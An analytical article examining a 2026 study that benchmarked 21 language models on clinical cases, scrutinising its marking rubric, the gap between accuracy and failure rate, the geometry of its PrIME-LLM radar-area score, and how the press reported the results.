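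Rao, like Succi, attributes it to the first of these, as she told Fierce Healthcare in *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Fang and colleagues' results give this some support, since their models' early answers were much less accurate than their late ones. But Fang's models had to name the one correct diagnosis, which may be impossible with half the facts. To answer a differential diagnosis question, a model only has to identify which conditions are still possible, and the case's author thought the facts were sufficient for that.

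The argument is weaker if the researchers sent the pages of patient information separately. A model might then have given a diagnosis after the first page and kept to it when asked the question. In Fang's study, models gave over 55% of their answers within the first two turns, despite being told to wait. The transcripts would show whether this happened in the MESH study. The researchers could measure the effect on later questions by repeating them with the model's earlier answers removed, as Huang and colleagues did.

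### Three runs and 16,254 responses

Each model went through every case three times, without access to its answers from the other runs. The 16,254 responses amount to 258 per model in each run.

The whole number suggests that the count includes the same 258 questions for every model. But the researchers treated three of the 21 models as unable to accept images, and did not score those models on questions that required interpreting an image. The total of 16,254 therefore seems to be the number of responses the researchers collected or planned for, and the number they scored must be somewhat lower.

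The three text-only models also took a slightly different test, which left out the questions with images. Of the other 18 models, seven did significantly better on questions with images than on those without, by 6 to 10 percentage points, and 11 showed no significant difference. Leaving out the image questions may have slightly lowered the text-only models' scores, if those models would also have found them easier. The effect on overall accuracy is probably small unless image questions made up a large share of the 258 questions.

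Average scores barely changed between runs. The standard error of a model's overall accuracy, which measures the uncertainty in the average, was at most about 0.02, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain a high score. But a model's individual answers could still vary, because it could fail ten questions in one run and ten different ones in the next and keep the same average. Laban and colleagues measured this inconsistency by repeating each conversation ten times, and found a gap of about 50 points between a model's best and worst results on the same task. Consistent answers matter more than a stable average to a doctor or patient who asks a question only once.

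### Search and reasoning settings

The researchers used the models' default settings. They switched off web search, along with browsing and other retrieval features wherever possible. If a model had an optional reasoning setting, they left it off "in order to assess the base models only." They wanted a controlled comparison between developers, in which no model benefited from a feature that another lacked.

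Leaving reasoning off is hard to reconcile with the way Rao and colleagues grouped the models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answers directly unless the user turns on a mode called extended thinking. With that mode off, the study tested the model without its extra reasoning steps but counted its scores in the reasoning group. GPT-o1 and DeepSeek R1 have no such switch and always work through intermediate steps. The instructions to keep the defaults and to leave reasoning off also conflict for any model that reasons by default. Rao and colleagues do not list in the main text which mode each model ran in.

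The grouping fits the study's definition, which depends on what the developer optimized a model for, not on what the model did during the test. But the reasoning group's higher scores could reflect better training or more recent release dates as well as the reasoning itself. The group also included at least one model that was probably not using its full ability, so the benefit of reasoning may be larger than the study found. Running the same model on the same cases with reasoning on and off would have measured that benefit directly.

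Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their results are a baseline "rather than maximal achievable performance." The models ran without search, optional reasoning, clinical guidelines, calculators or other software tools. This baseline is useful for comparing models and tracking progress across generations. It is less suited to supporting the paper's warning about products that vendors market to patients, because those products may combine a model with search, reasoning and medical sources. The authors expect such additions to help most with the later steps of a case, which would mean the differential diagnosis improves least, but they did not test this.

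## How the answers were marked

Nine medical students, all co-authors of the paper, marked the models' answers. The models replied in free text, but the MSD Manual's answer key is a set of options to tick, so a student had to read each reply and decide which options it corresponded to. Rao and colleagues describe the rubric as "deterministic," which suggests the same set of options always earned the same mark. A model received full credit only if its answer explicitly included every correct option and left out every incorrect one.

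### One answer, from text to mark

Suppose the differential diagnosis question for the man with the testicular mass had six options, and the answer key accepted testicular cancer, lymphoma and testicular cyst but rejected hydrocele (fluid around the testis), epididymitis (inflammation of the epididymis) and varicocele. The example is invented, but the conditions come from Unbound Medicine's list of causes, *Testicular mass or swelling*.

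A model's answer gives cancer as the main concern and lymphoma or a benign cyst as possibilities. It adds that a varicocele is unlikely, though an ultrasound would rule it out. The student ticks cancer, lymphoma and cyst, and leaves hydrocele and epididymitis blank because the answer doesn't mention them. Varicocele is harder to mark because the wording can be read two ways. If the student takes it as dismissed and leaves it blank, the answer gets full credit. Ticking it because it stays on the list until the ultrasound would add an incorrect option, and the answer would lose full credit.

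The rule that a model must name a condition explicitly settles many doubtful answers, but probably not this one. The right reading also depends on the question's wording. If a model says an ultrasound is still needed to rule out a condition, that condition seems to be one that "cannot be excluded," but the same remark reads more like a dismissal if the question asks what the differential "should include."

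### Whether the models saw the options

The paper's main text does not make clear whether the models saw the list of options or had to name the conditions themselves. The models received the questions in the Manual's wording, and a question such as "which of the following?" makes little sense without a list. Rao and colleagues also described the 2023 differential questions as a choice among several conditions.

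The models probably saw the answer options, although other remarks suggest that the questions were open-ended. Rao has spoken of the "open-ended start of a case," and in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, Succi said that the model "has to form its own differential." But he also said that the model orders its own laboratory tests and gets information based on them, which did not happen in this study, so he was probably describing the method loosely. The free-text answers are not evidence either way, because a chatbot usually replies in sentences even when it has a list to choose from.

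If the models were given a list of candidate conditions, the test measured whether they could recognize the right ones, which is easier than recalling them. A doctor or patient who types a case into a chatbot doesn't usually supply such a list, so the models might do worse in ordinary use.

The low scores would mean something different if the models did not see the options, because a model could then write a sensible list and still fail by leaving out one condition that the case's author happened to include. If a model named a condition that was not among the options, the student would have nothing to match it to. The student also could not tell whether the model had considered and rejected a missing condition or had never thought of it.

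### Accuracy and failure rate

Rao and colleagues report two measures based on the marks. Accuracy is the mean proportion correct per question, averaged over the three runs. The failure rate is the proportion of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. Three runs of the invented question show how the two can diverge:

| Run | Conditions the model includes | Options judged correctly | Fully correct |
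|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer, lymphoma, cyst | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | Cancer, lymphoma | 5 of 6 | No |
| 3 | Cancer, lymphoma, cyst, hydrocele, varicocele | 4 of 6 | No |

If each option counts equally, accuracy is 83%, the average of 100%, 83% and 67%. But the model failed two of the three runs, so its failure rate is 67%.

The example assumes that a partly correct answer earns credit for each option the model got right, as in 2023. But the 2026 paper explains only when a model earned full credit, not how much a partly correct answer was worth. "Proportion correct" could also mean the proportion of the three runs that were entirely right, with no partial credit.

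The results all but rule out that last reading, so the accuracy figures almost certainly include partial credit. If every answer were simply right or wrong, accuracy and failure rate would add up to 100%. But on differential diagnosis, Peter Attia puts accuracy at about 75%, while the failure rates are above 80%. Even if a question counted as failed unless all three runs got it right, a failure rate of 80% would allow an accuracy of at most 73%, and only if the model had answered every failed question correctly in exactly two runs.

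The rule for awarding partial credit could greatly change the scores. Run 3 earns 67% if every option counts. Chai and Zomorrodi's rule gives credit for the share of correct options selected. Run 3 earns 100% under that rule because the model named all three correct conditions. It earns 33% if each incorrect condition cancels a correct one. Without knowing the rule, readers can't tell exactly what an accuracy of 75% means.

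A model can have an accuracy of 75% and a failure rate above 80%. Suppose a question has six options and the model has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all six right is 0.75 to the sixth power, or about 18%, so its failure rate would be about 82%.

This is only an illustration. Rao and colleagues do not give the number of options per question in the main text, and the result depends heavily on it:

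| Number of options | Failure rate if the model judges 75% correctly | If 90% | If 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 68% | 34% | 19% |
| 6 | 82% | 47% | 26% |
| 8 | 90% | 57% | 34% |

Real errors are not independent either. A model that misreads the examination may misjudge several conditions at once, then get everything right in the next case. This clustering leaves more answers fully correct at the same accuracy, so the failure rate is lower than in the table.

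We can estimate how wrong the failed answers were without assuming that errors are independent. If 20% of answers are perfect and the average over all answers is 75%, the other 80% must average about 69%. With six options and equal credit for each, that is roughly two wrong judgments per failed answer. If each failed answer had only one wrong judgment, overall accuracy would have been about 87%. Unless the lists of options were very short, many of the failed answers contained more than one error.

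### Comparing question types

All-or-nothing marking lowers scores more on questions with several correct options. A final diagnosis question usually needs only one decision, whereas a differential question needs one for each condition. In the table above, a model that gets each decision right 75% of the time fails 25% of questions that need one decision and 82% of those that need six.

Accuracy is fairer, but it may still produce higher scores on questions with a single answer. Suppose a final diagnosis question has six options, one of them correct, and each option counts equally. A model that picks the wrong condition makes two errors, including that condition and leaving out the right one, but it correctly leaves out the other four and so earns 67%. A model that picked one option at random would average 72%. On a differential question with three correct options out of six, a model that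 guessed at random whether to include each option would average only 50%. The rule for partial credit is unstated, so it is unclear whether this happened in the study.

Mass General Brigham's press release, the best-known summary of the results, appears to mix the two measures. It says that all the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time. The second figure is the strict failure rate. The first is probably accuracy, since Attia reports failure rates on final diagnosis only as "below 40%," which would be an odd way to describe rates under 10%. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) went further and presented the difference between the two figures as the gap between a search engine and a clinician.

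A fair comparison of final and differential diagnosis uses the same measure for both. Compared with diagnostic testing, accuracy in the paper's regression was 13 percentage points higher on final diagnosis and 8 points lower on differential diagnosis, a gap of 21 points. On Attia's figures, the gap in failure rates is more than 40 points. Differential diagnosis is worse on both measures, but much of the larger gap comes from how the answers were marked.

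### The case for all-or-nothing marking

A differential diagnosis is useful only if a doctor can act on it. Omitting a condition can mean that the doctor never orders the test that would find it, and including an unnecessary one can lead to needless tests. In the Medical Economics interview, Succi asked whether a model had delayed a stroke patient's care by an hour "because it was working through differentials that should not have been there."

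Under the MESH rule, a model also can't score well by listing every option, because it would fail any question with at least one incorrect option. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by a physician writing as allenlimd, criticizes a different clinical reasoning benchmark for allowing this. That benchmark's rubric for treatment decisions adds points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a long, unselective answer can beat a focused one.

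But a marking rule can penalize extra conditions without giving a near miss the same zero as a useless answer. Under the rule that lets each incorrect condition cancel a correct one, a model that selected all six options in the invented question would earn nothing, while one whose only error was leaving out the cyst would earn two-thirds of the credit.

### Errors that receive the same mark

The failure rate treats a harmless extra condition and a missed emergency alike. *Testicular Masses* (Lassen, 1998), a guide for family physicians, separates diagnoses a doctor must not miss, such as testicular cancer and torsion (in which the cord twists and cuts off the blood supply), from benign ones that a primary care doctor can often manage easily, such as hydrocele and varicocele. A model that names every correct condition but adds varicocele fails the question, and so does one that leaves out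 only cancer. Giving equal credit for each option doesn't fix this, because both models would score five out of six.

Doctors do not weigh these errors equally. In *Acute Scrotum*, its teaching material on sudden scrotal pain and swelling, the American Urological Association accepts a small rate of operations that find nothing needing surgery, because this lowers the risk of missing a critical diagnosis. A model that followed the same principle would sometimes keep an unlikely but dangerous condition on its list, and it would not get full credit if the answer key left that condition out.

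The order of the list does not count either. A model that lists cancer first, as Merck Manuals does, gets the same mark as one that lists it last, after several less likely conditions.

The failure rate also does not show whether the models' lists were too short or too long. If the models settle too early on a single answer, as Rao and colleagues argue, their lists would be too short. Succi told Healthcare Innovation that the models failed at "getting the full list," but his worry about the stroke patient concerns lists that are too long. The two problems call for different remedies, since a doctor can strike out an unnecessary condition more easily than notice a missing one. The researchers could distinguish them by counting omissions and additions separately. Their marking sheets may already allow this, but they do not report these counts in the main text.

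*Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department* used graded marks instead. An answer earned 1 point if its main diagnosis was correct and 0.75 if the correct diagnosis appeared only among the alternatives. Less precise versions of these answers earned 0.5 and 0.25. The investigators wanted to avoid penalizing incomplete answers that still showed adequate reasoning. However, their scale gives credit for any differential that contains the eventual diagnosis, even if it leaves out many other possibilities, so it would not identify the incomplete lists that the MESH researchers were looking for.

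### How consistent the marking was

Nine students marked the answers, with one student assigned to each answer, whereas the 2023 study had two scorers, who never disagreed. Rao and colleagues do not explain the change, but the workload was much larger. If the students shared the 16,254 responses equally, each marked about 1,800, and having a second student mark every answer would have doubled that.

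Susana Manso García, a general practitioner commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, said that using medical students to evaluate the answers introduced some subjectivity. The amount depends largely on whether the models were given the answer options. If they were, most answers probably repeated the options' wording, and matching answers to options took care more than medical expertise. The perfect agreement in 2023 supports this, although it involved only one model.

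Marking diagnoses without a list of options is much less reliable. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, a comparison of language models with software for rare diseases, cites an earlier study in which two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores for 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In one case it describes, the correct diagnosis was a *Staphylococcus aureus* infection of the blood and of a vascular graft. GPT-4 suggested an infection of the aortic valve, which was similar but did not identify the bacterium, so scorers could reasonably differ on how much credit to give.

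The MESH researchers report no measure of agreement between scorers in the main text. Different students typically marked the three runs of a case, so one unusually harsh marker was less likely to lower a model's score in all three. The averages barely changed from run to run, so the students were probably about equally strict overall. But this evidence is indirect, because students could disagree about many individual answers and still produce similar averages, and the averages would not reveal a misreading that all the students shared.

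The researchers could have tested directly whether students marked consistently by having two of them mark the same few hundred answers. Most answers to differential questions fail, so two students would often agree by chance. If each failed 80% of the answers at random, they would still agree 68% of the time. The comparison would therefore need a statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa.

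Occasional marking errors would not explain the poor differentials. In the illustration with six options, if a student misread 2% of the model's judgments, the failure rate would rise from 82% to 84%. The same error rate would matter more for a very good model. One that judged 98% of the options correctly should fail 11% of questions, but would appear to fail 21%. Under all-or-nothing marking, one misreading is enough to fail a perfect answer but rarely enough to make a bad answer pass. Inconsistent marking is therefore a bigger problem for comparing strong models, or for measuring their progress, than for the finding that all 21 did badly.

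The main text also does not mention hiding the models' names from the students. A student who expected a newer model to do better might have marked its hedged answers more leniently. The strict rubric leaves less room for this bias than an overall rating would, and such bias could hardly explain a weakness that every model shared.

### The judgment behind the answer key

Even if a student marked every answer consistently, the scores could only be as accurate as the answer key. Rao and colleagues' view that the Manual's answers represent the standard of care has some support, because experts write the Manual and it is peer reviewed. The view is particularly reasonable for questions about established treatments. It is less convincing for a differential diagnosis, because no test result can establish which conditions a doctor ought to have considered. The eventual diagnosis confirms one condition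 on the list, but whether the others belonged there is a matter of judgment.

The Manual's wording leaves room for different judgments. In MSD Manuals' *74 YO Woman with an episode of confusion*, the question is about "common and/or dangerous" diagnoses that the history and examination cannot exclude. Answering it requires judging whether a condition is still possible and whether it is common or dangerous enough to include, with no numerical threshold for either.

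Merck Manuals' *Weight loss and dizziness in a 29-year-old man* omits the words "common and/or dangerous" from its question about which diagnoses the history and examination cannot exclude. According to the accompanying comment, sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can cause the man's low blood pressure and fast pulse, but his slowly progressive illness and lack of fever "do not suggest sepsis." That is a good reason to consider sepsis unlikely, but a weaker reason to say that the doctor has excluded it, which is what the question is about. A cautious answer that kept sepsis on the list would apparently fail, although some doctors might agree with it.

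Such disagreements would affect doctors' scores too. A doctor who agreed with the key on 90% of options would fail a six-option question 47% of the time if the disagreements were independent. A failure rate of zero is therefore an unrealistic standard for both doctors and models.

However, debatable options alone are unlikely to explain the models' results. Suppose a model judges every clear-cut option correctly and matches the key on debatable ones half the time. With one debatable option out of six, it would fail 50% of questions but have an accuracy of 92%. With two, it would fail 75% of questions and have an accuracy of 83%. Its accuracy would fall to 75%, the level Attia gives for differential diagnosis, only if three of the six options were debatable, which would be a remarkably high proportion for peer-reviewed teaching cases.

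## The PrIME-LLM score

The Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs (PrIME-LLM) is a single score meant to measure how well a model handles a whole case. HealthDay reported that it was the study's primary outcome. It combines a model's accuracy on the five question types. Rao and colleagues say it "rewards balanced competence" in a way that a simple average does not.

### From five accuracies to one number

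The calculation starts with a radar plot, a chart that here has five equally spaced axes extending from its center, one for each question type. A model's accuracy on each type is a point on that type's axis, from 0 at the center to 1 at the tip, and lines between neighboring points form a polygon. The score is the area of this polygon divided by the area of a perfect model's polygon, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated it separately for each run, which gave 63 scores for the 21 models.

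They describe the score in words, but a formula follows from the geometry. Lines from the center to the five points divide the polygon into five triangles. The triangle between the first two axes has sides a1 and a2, the accuracies on those axes, with an angle of 72° between them. Its area is ½ × a1 × a2 × sin 72°. In a perfect polygon, each triangle has an area of ½ × sin 72°. That factor cancels in the division, which leaves:

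score = (a1a2 + a2a3 + a3a4 + a4a5 + a5a1) / 5

The score is therefore the average of five products, each found by multiplying two neighboring accuracies. *Spie charts for quantifying treatment effectiveness and safety* (Daly, Mbuagbaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the same formula for four axes. The worked examples below use the five-axis formula and do not come from the MESH paper.

In the paper's figure, the axes run in the order differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous. The last is next to the first, because the axes form a circle. Suppose a strong model has accuracies of 0.75, 0.80, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.93 in that order:

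| Neighboring question types | Product of accuracies |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis × diagnostic testing | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.600 |
| Diagnostic testing × final diagnosis | 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776 |
| Final diagnosis × management | 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873 |
| Management × miscellaneous | 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.837 |
| Miscellaneous × differential diagnosis | 0.93 × 0.75 = 0.698 |
| Score (average of the five products) | 0.757 |

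The score of 0.757 is lower than the mean of the five accuracies, 0.87, almost entirely because the score multiplies accuracies together. A model with the same accuracy a on every question type has a score of a squared, and 0.87 squared also rounds to 0.757. The unevenness from the weak differential lowers the score by only 0.0002.

Mass General Brigham gives the scores as percentages, from 64% to 78%, which readers could mistake for accuracies. The square root of a score is roughly the average accuracy, so a score of 64% means about 80% accuracy, and a score of 78% means about 88%.

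### How much the score adds to accuracy

The models' overall accuracies ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and their PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78. Rao and colleagues take the wider spread as a sign that raw accuracy "obscures important differences in multidimensional reasoning."

Squaring the accuracies would produce about the same spread as the reported scores, which span 14 points. The square of 0.81 is 0.66 and the square of 0.90 is 0.81, so a gap of 9 points becomes one of 15. Cubing the accuracies would widen the gap to 20 points without adding any information about the models. Squaring also magnifies differences due to chance. Near an accuracy of 0.85, it turns a difference of 1 point into about 1.7 points.

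The advantage of reasoning models fits the same pattern. In the paper's regressions, they were ahead of the other models by 4 points on accuracy and 7 points on the score, which is close to 4 times 1.7, or 6.8.

The reported scores are slightly lower than the squared accuracies, probably because the two measures weight the questions differently. Differential diagnosis, the hardest question type, makes up about 29 of the 258 questions (11%) but is one of the score's five axes. If overall accuracy counts every question equally, differential diagnosis affects it less than it affects the score. In the worked example, accuracy would be about 88% with differential diagnosis weighted at 11%, and 87% with it weighted at 20%.

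The score also ranks the models in almost the same order as accuracy does. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98, where 1 would mean they were identical. With 21 models, that means a model typically moves by about one place. The correlation is more evidence against Rao and colleagues' claim that accuracy hides important differences than for it, although they cite it alongside that claim. A hospital that chose a model by its score would usually make the same or nearly the same choice as one that used accuracy.

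Models with similar accuracy may have very different strengths. The radar plots can show this because they display all five accuracies, but the area discards that information, just as an average does.

### Whether the score rewards balance

A model can achieve a high score without performing well in every domain, contrary to what Rao and colleagues say. A model that was perfect on four question types but only 50% accurate on differential diagnosis would score 0.80, higher than the 0.78 of Grok 4 and GPT-5, the top scorers in the study.

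Peter Attia illustrates the supposed penalty with a model that averages 85% accuracy but gets only 50% on one question type. He says the gap would lower its score more than its average. If its other four accuracies are equal, each must be about 94%, and its score is 0.715. A model with 85% on every question type would score 0.723. The penalty is therefore less than 0.01, even though most doctors would consider the weakness disqualifying.

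An uneven model can score higher than a balanced one with the same average. Accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 average 0.8 and give a score of 0.65, while an accuracy of 0.8 on every question type gives 0.64.

Rewriting the formula shows why. Let m be the mean of the five accuracies and d1 to d5 the amounts by which each differs from it. Then:

score = m² + (d1d2 + d2d3 + d3d4 + d4d5 + d5d1) / 5

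Only the second part depends on balance. Two weak question types next to each other raise the score, because their differences are both negative and so have a positive product. Two strong neighbors also raise it, while a strong type next to a weak one lowers it.

In the MESH study, this second part was probably very small. It comes to about −0.0005 when calculated from the average differences between question types in the paper's regression. The PrIME-LLM scores are therefore close to the square of an average that gives each question type equal weight.

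The formula doesn't give developers a particular reason to improve a model's weakest question type either. The benefit of improving on one type depends on the model's accuracy on the two neighboring types, not on how weak it is at that type. In the worked example, raising differential diagnosis from 0.75 to 0.85 adds 3.5 points to the score, while raising management from 0.90 to 1.00 adds 3.8.

### The order of the axes

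A model with accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, charted in that order, scores 0.65. Rearranging the same accuracies on the chart as 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 lowers the score to 0.60. The model beats the balanced model with the same average in the first order but loses to it in the second.

Researchers in other fields have criticized radar charts for this. Feldman, in *Filled Radar Charts Should not be Used to Compare Social Indicators*, argues that the areas are unsuitable for comparisons because moving a measure to a different axis can reverse a ranking. Daly's team found such changes when comparing 13 dietary oils and fats on four blood lipid measures. Safflower oil ranked fourth with the axes in one order and sixth in another, while beef fat rose from eleventh to ninth.

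Daly and colleagues also give the number of possible orders, which is (J − 1)!/2 for J axes, or 12 for five. The MESH team's order has the advantage of following the clinical workflow. But a radar plot joins the last axis to the first, and the miscellaneous questions have no natural place in the workflow or on the plot. In the published order they are next to differential diagnosis, so a model's score for general knowledge affects how much its differential diagnosis score counts.

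Given the average differences between question types in the study, changing the order would move the score by at most about half a point. This could reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models but could not explain the 14-point gap between the highest and lowest scores. The order matters more when a model's abilities are very uneven, which is when a measure of balance would be most useful.

Averaged over all 12 orders, unevenness among the five accuracies lowers the score by a quarter of their variance (the average of their squared differences from the mean). This supports the authors' intuition that area favors balance, but the penalty is small, and any single order can weaken or reverse it.

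A fixed rule for choosing the order would stop researchers from picking whichever order suits them. *Multidimensional mechanics*, which uses radar charts to compare biological tissues, chooses the order with the largest total area. That rule is unsuitable for measuring balance because it tends to put strong results next to each other, which favors uneven results. Applied to the worked example alone, it would give 0.759, slightly more than a perfectly balanced model with the same average would score.

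Daly and colleagues prefer a spie chart, which replaces the triangles with slices of a circle. With equal slices, the result is the average of the squared accuracies, so their order no longer matters. However, the spie chart would make the problem of balance worse, because squaring each accuracy separately rewards unevenness. The model with three accuracies of 1 and two of 0.5 would get 0.70, against 0.64 for the balanced model.

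### What the score does well

The PrIME-LLM score is simple to calculate and easy to draw. It gives each question type equal weight in the average, regardless of how many questions that type has. This nearly doubles the influence of differential diagnosis compared with counting every question equally, which suits a study concerned with early reasoning. If every question counted equally, a test with hundreds of easy knowledge questions and a few hard diagnostic ones would produce a high score that mostly reflected knowledge.

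Most of this benefit comes from averaging the five accuracies with equal weight, which doesn't require a polygon. Equal weighting is also a judgment about what matters, because it gives a fifth of the weight to miscellaneous questions, which mostly test general knowledge. Mass General Brigham's press release mentions only the four clinical stages when it describes the score.

Rao and colleagues say that the score can be applied to any clinical benchmark with several tasks, with one corner of the polygon for each. The benchmark needs at least three tasks, since two points do not enclose an area. *The Shape of Relations to Come*, a paper on radar charts in the study of human behavior, points out that the order of the axes cannot matter when there are three. Six axes have 60 possible orders, and eight have 2,520.

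Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of Five Leading Large Language Models*, used radar chart areas to rank models that wrote educational material about infertility. Their chart had six axes, three for readability and three for the quality of the content. Kimi 2.5 had the largest area and DeepSeek-R1 the second largest, although their texts were the hardest to read. The gap between these two models' strengths and weaknesses was much wider than for the MESH models.

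The order of the axes could make a large difference to such models' scores. A model that scores 90 out of 100 on all three quality measures and 40 on all three readability measures has an area of 44% of the maximum if the quality measures are side by side, but 36% if quality and readability alternate. A model with 65 on every measure gets 42% either way, so the order determines which of the two scores higher.

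### Other ways to combine the results

A geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five accuracies, would penalize uneven performance more reliably. The order of the accuracies does not affect it, and an uneven model always scores lower than a balanced one with the same average. Reporting the lowest of the five accuracies is stricter still.

| Accuracies, in axis order | Mean | PrIME-LLM | Geometric mean | Lowest |
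|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all five | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.5, then 1 on the other four | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. The 2010 version replaced an arithmetic mean with a geometric one (Anand, 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). NYU DRI's *What the new HDI tells us about Africa* defends the change against critics who said the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. According to that defense, the purpose was to keep strength in one area from fully making up for weakness in another.

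The geometric mean has its own drawback, since a single zero reduces the whole result to zero. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) reanalyzed scores that others had given GPT-5 on ten broad abilities. The arithmetic mean was 58%, but the geometric mean was only 16%, even after he replaced the zero for long-term memory storage with a tiny positive value. Fourati's own measure averages results from a range of formulas, from lenient to strict. He considers the lowest score alone "too sparse," because it changes only when the weakest ability improves.

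No MESH model scored near zero on any question type, so a geometric mean would have been safe to use, but it would have changed little. In the worked example, the geometric mean is 0.866 and the arithmetic mean is 0.870. The accuracies are too similar for any mild penalty to have much effect. The lowest accuracy would show the weakness more clearly, because it would usually be the accuracy on differential diagnosis, the study's main concern.

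Publishing the five accuracies beside the composite means readers don't have to rely on any one formula. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) recommend something similar in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. They make a composite optional in their own scoring scheme and ask for the separate scores alongside it, warning that similar totals can hide clinically important differences between models. They also record dangerous errors separately so that a high total cannot hide them.

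Jiang and colleagues cite the MESH study for its finding on differential diagnosis but do not use its polygon score. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a criticism of the PrIME-LLM formula or used the score by name to rank newer models.

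## What the models scored on each type of question

Rao and colleagues compared the five question types with a regression that adjusted for the patient's age and sex and for whether the model was a reasoning model. The baseline was diagnostic testing, the questions about which tests to order. Compared with that baseline, models averaged 13 percentage points higher on final diagnosis (a coefficient of 0.13), 8 points higher on miscellaneous questions, 5 points higher on management, and 8 points lower on differential diagnosis.

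| Question type | Difference from diagnostic testing, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Estimated average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | −8 (−9 to −6) | 73% |
| Diagnostic testing | Baseline | 81% |
| Management | +5 (4 to 7) | 86% |
| Miscellaneous | +8 (7 to 9) | 89% |
| Final diagnosis | +13 (12 to 15) | 94% |

The coefficients come from Rao and colleagues, but the accuracies in the last column are estimates. The PrIME-LLM scores average about 0.72, and a score is close to the square of a model's mean accuracy over the five question types, so the mean accuracy is about 85%. The five distances from the diagnostic testing baseline, including zero for the baseline itself, average 3.6 points. Subtracting this average from the mean accuracy gives about 81% for diagnostic testing, and adding each distance to that figure gives the other accuracies. The estimates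 agree well with Peter Attia's figures of about 75% for differential diagnosis and 85% to 95% for final diagnosis and management.

The confidence intervals are only two or three points wide, which is too narrow for patients in general, given that the study used 29 cases. In 2023, with 36 cases and a single model, the interval for differential diagnosis was 14 points wide. Much of the extra precision in 2026 probably comes from having 21 models answer the same questions, which doesn't add patients. The intervals reflect how precisely the researchers measured the gaps on these particular cases, and a new set of cases could easily move a coefficient outside its interval.

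Individual models mostly followed the same pattern. Accuracy was higher on final diagnosis than on diagnostic testing by 12 points for GPT-4o (95% confidence interval 4 to 19), 15 points for DeepSeek V3 (11 to 19) and 16 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku (13 to 18). Rao and colleagues list 17 models with a significant difference. The list omits Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, two of the highest scorers, as well as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The strongest models may have narrowed the gap by getting better at choosing tests.

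In 2023, ChatGPT's accuracy on differential diagnosis was 9 points below its accuracy on testing, about the same gap as in 2026. Its accuracy on final diagnosis was 6 to 8 points above its accuracy on testing, depending on how one reads a misprinted coefficient, compared with 13 points in 2026. If the two studies are comparable at all, the models have improved most on final diagnosis. However, the 2023 intervals were wide, and the cases and marking have changed since.

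### The two headline figures

In the main text, Rao and colleagues describe failure rates on differential diagnosis as "often exceeding 0.80," which allows for exceptions. The press release, HealthDay, 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* and Hall's *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) all put the rate above 80% for every model.

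Both versions can be true, because the researchers also broke down the failure rates by the patient's age and sex. A model that fails 83% of differential questions overall might fail 75% of those about one age group and all of those about another. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the rate reached 100% for some models in certain scenarios. The word "often" may refer to these smaller groups, while the summaries give each model's overall rate.

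The other headline figure, from Mass General Brigham's press release, is that every model gave a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. Becker's gives another reason to read this as accuracy. It reports that the best-performing models had failure rates as low as 9% on final diagnosis, but the only upper limit it gives for the whole group is 40%, so it is unlikely that every model was fully correct more than 90% of the time.

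The estimate above puts the average accuracy on final diagnosis at 94%. A model with the lowest PrIME-LLM score, 0.64, would have a mean accuracy of about 80% over the five types and about 89% on final diagnosis. The word "all" in the press release may therefore be a slight overstatement.

| Measure | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 75% | About 90% or more |
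| Failure rate | Above 80% for every model | From 9% to just under 40% |

The press release pairs the accuracy for final diagnosis with the failure rate for differential diagnosis.

Some coverage went further and described incomplete lists as wrong diagnoses. OECD's *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says chatbots "gave incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases" when they had incomplete information. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) says the models "got it wrong 80% of the time." Those failures would include a list that named the patient's actual disease first but left out one plausible alternative. Nobody has reported how often the patient's actual disease was missing from the list.

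### Differences between models

Grok 4 had the highest PrIME-LLM score, 0.78, and its three runs ranged from 0.77 to 0.79. Mass General Brigham reports the same score for GPT-5. The leading group also included Claude 4.5 Opus, both Gemini 3.0 models and GPT-4.5. Many of the differences within this group were not statistically significant. Succi told Medical Economics that the latest models performed about equally well.

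The paper is inconsistent about which model came last. Its summary of key points and the press release both list Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 0.64 (0.63 to 0.65), but the paper's passage on pairwise comparisons lists Claude 3.5 Haiku as having the lowest scores. This makes little practical difference, because the same passage describes Claude 3.5 Haiku as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

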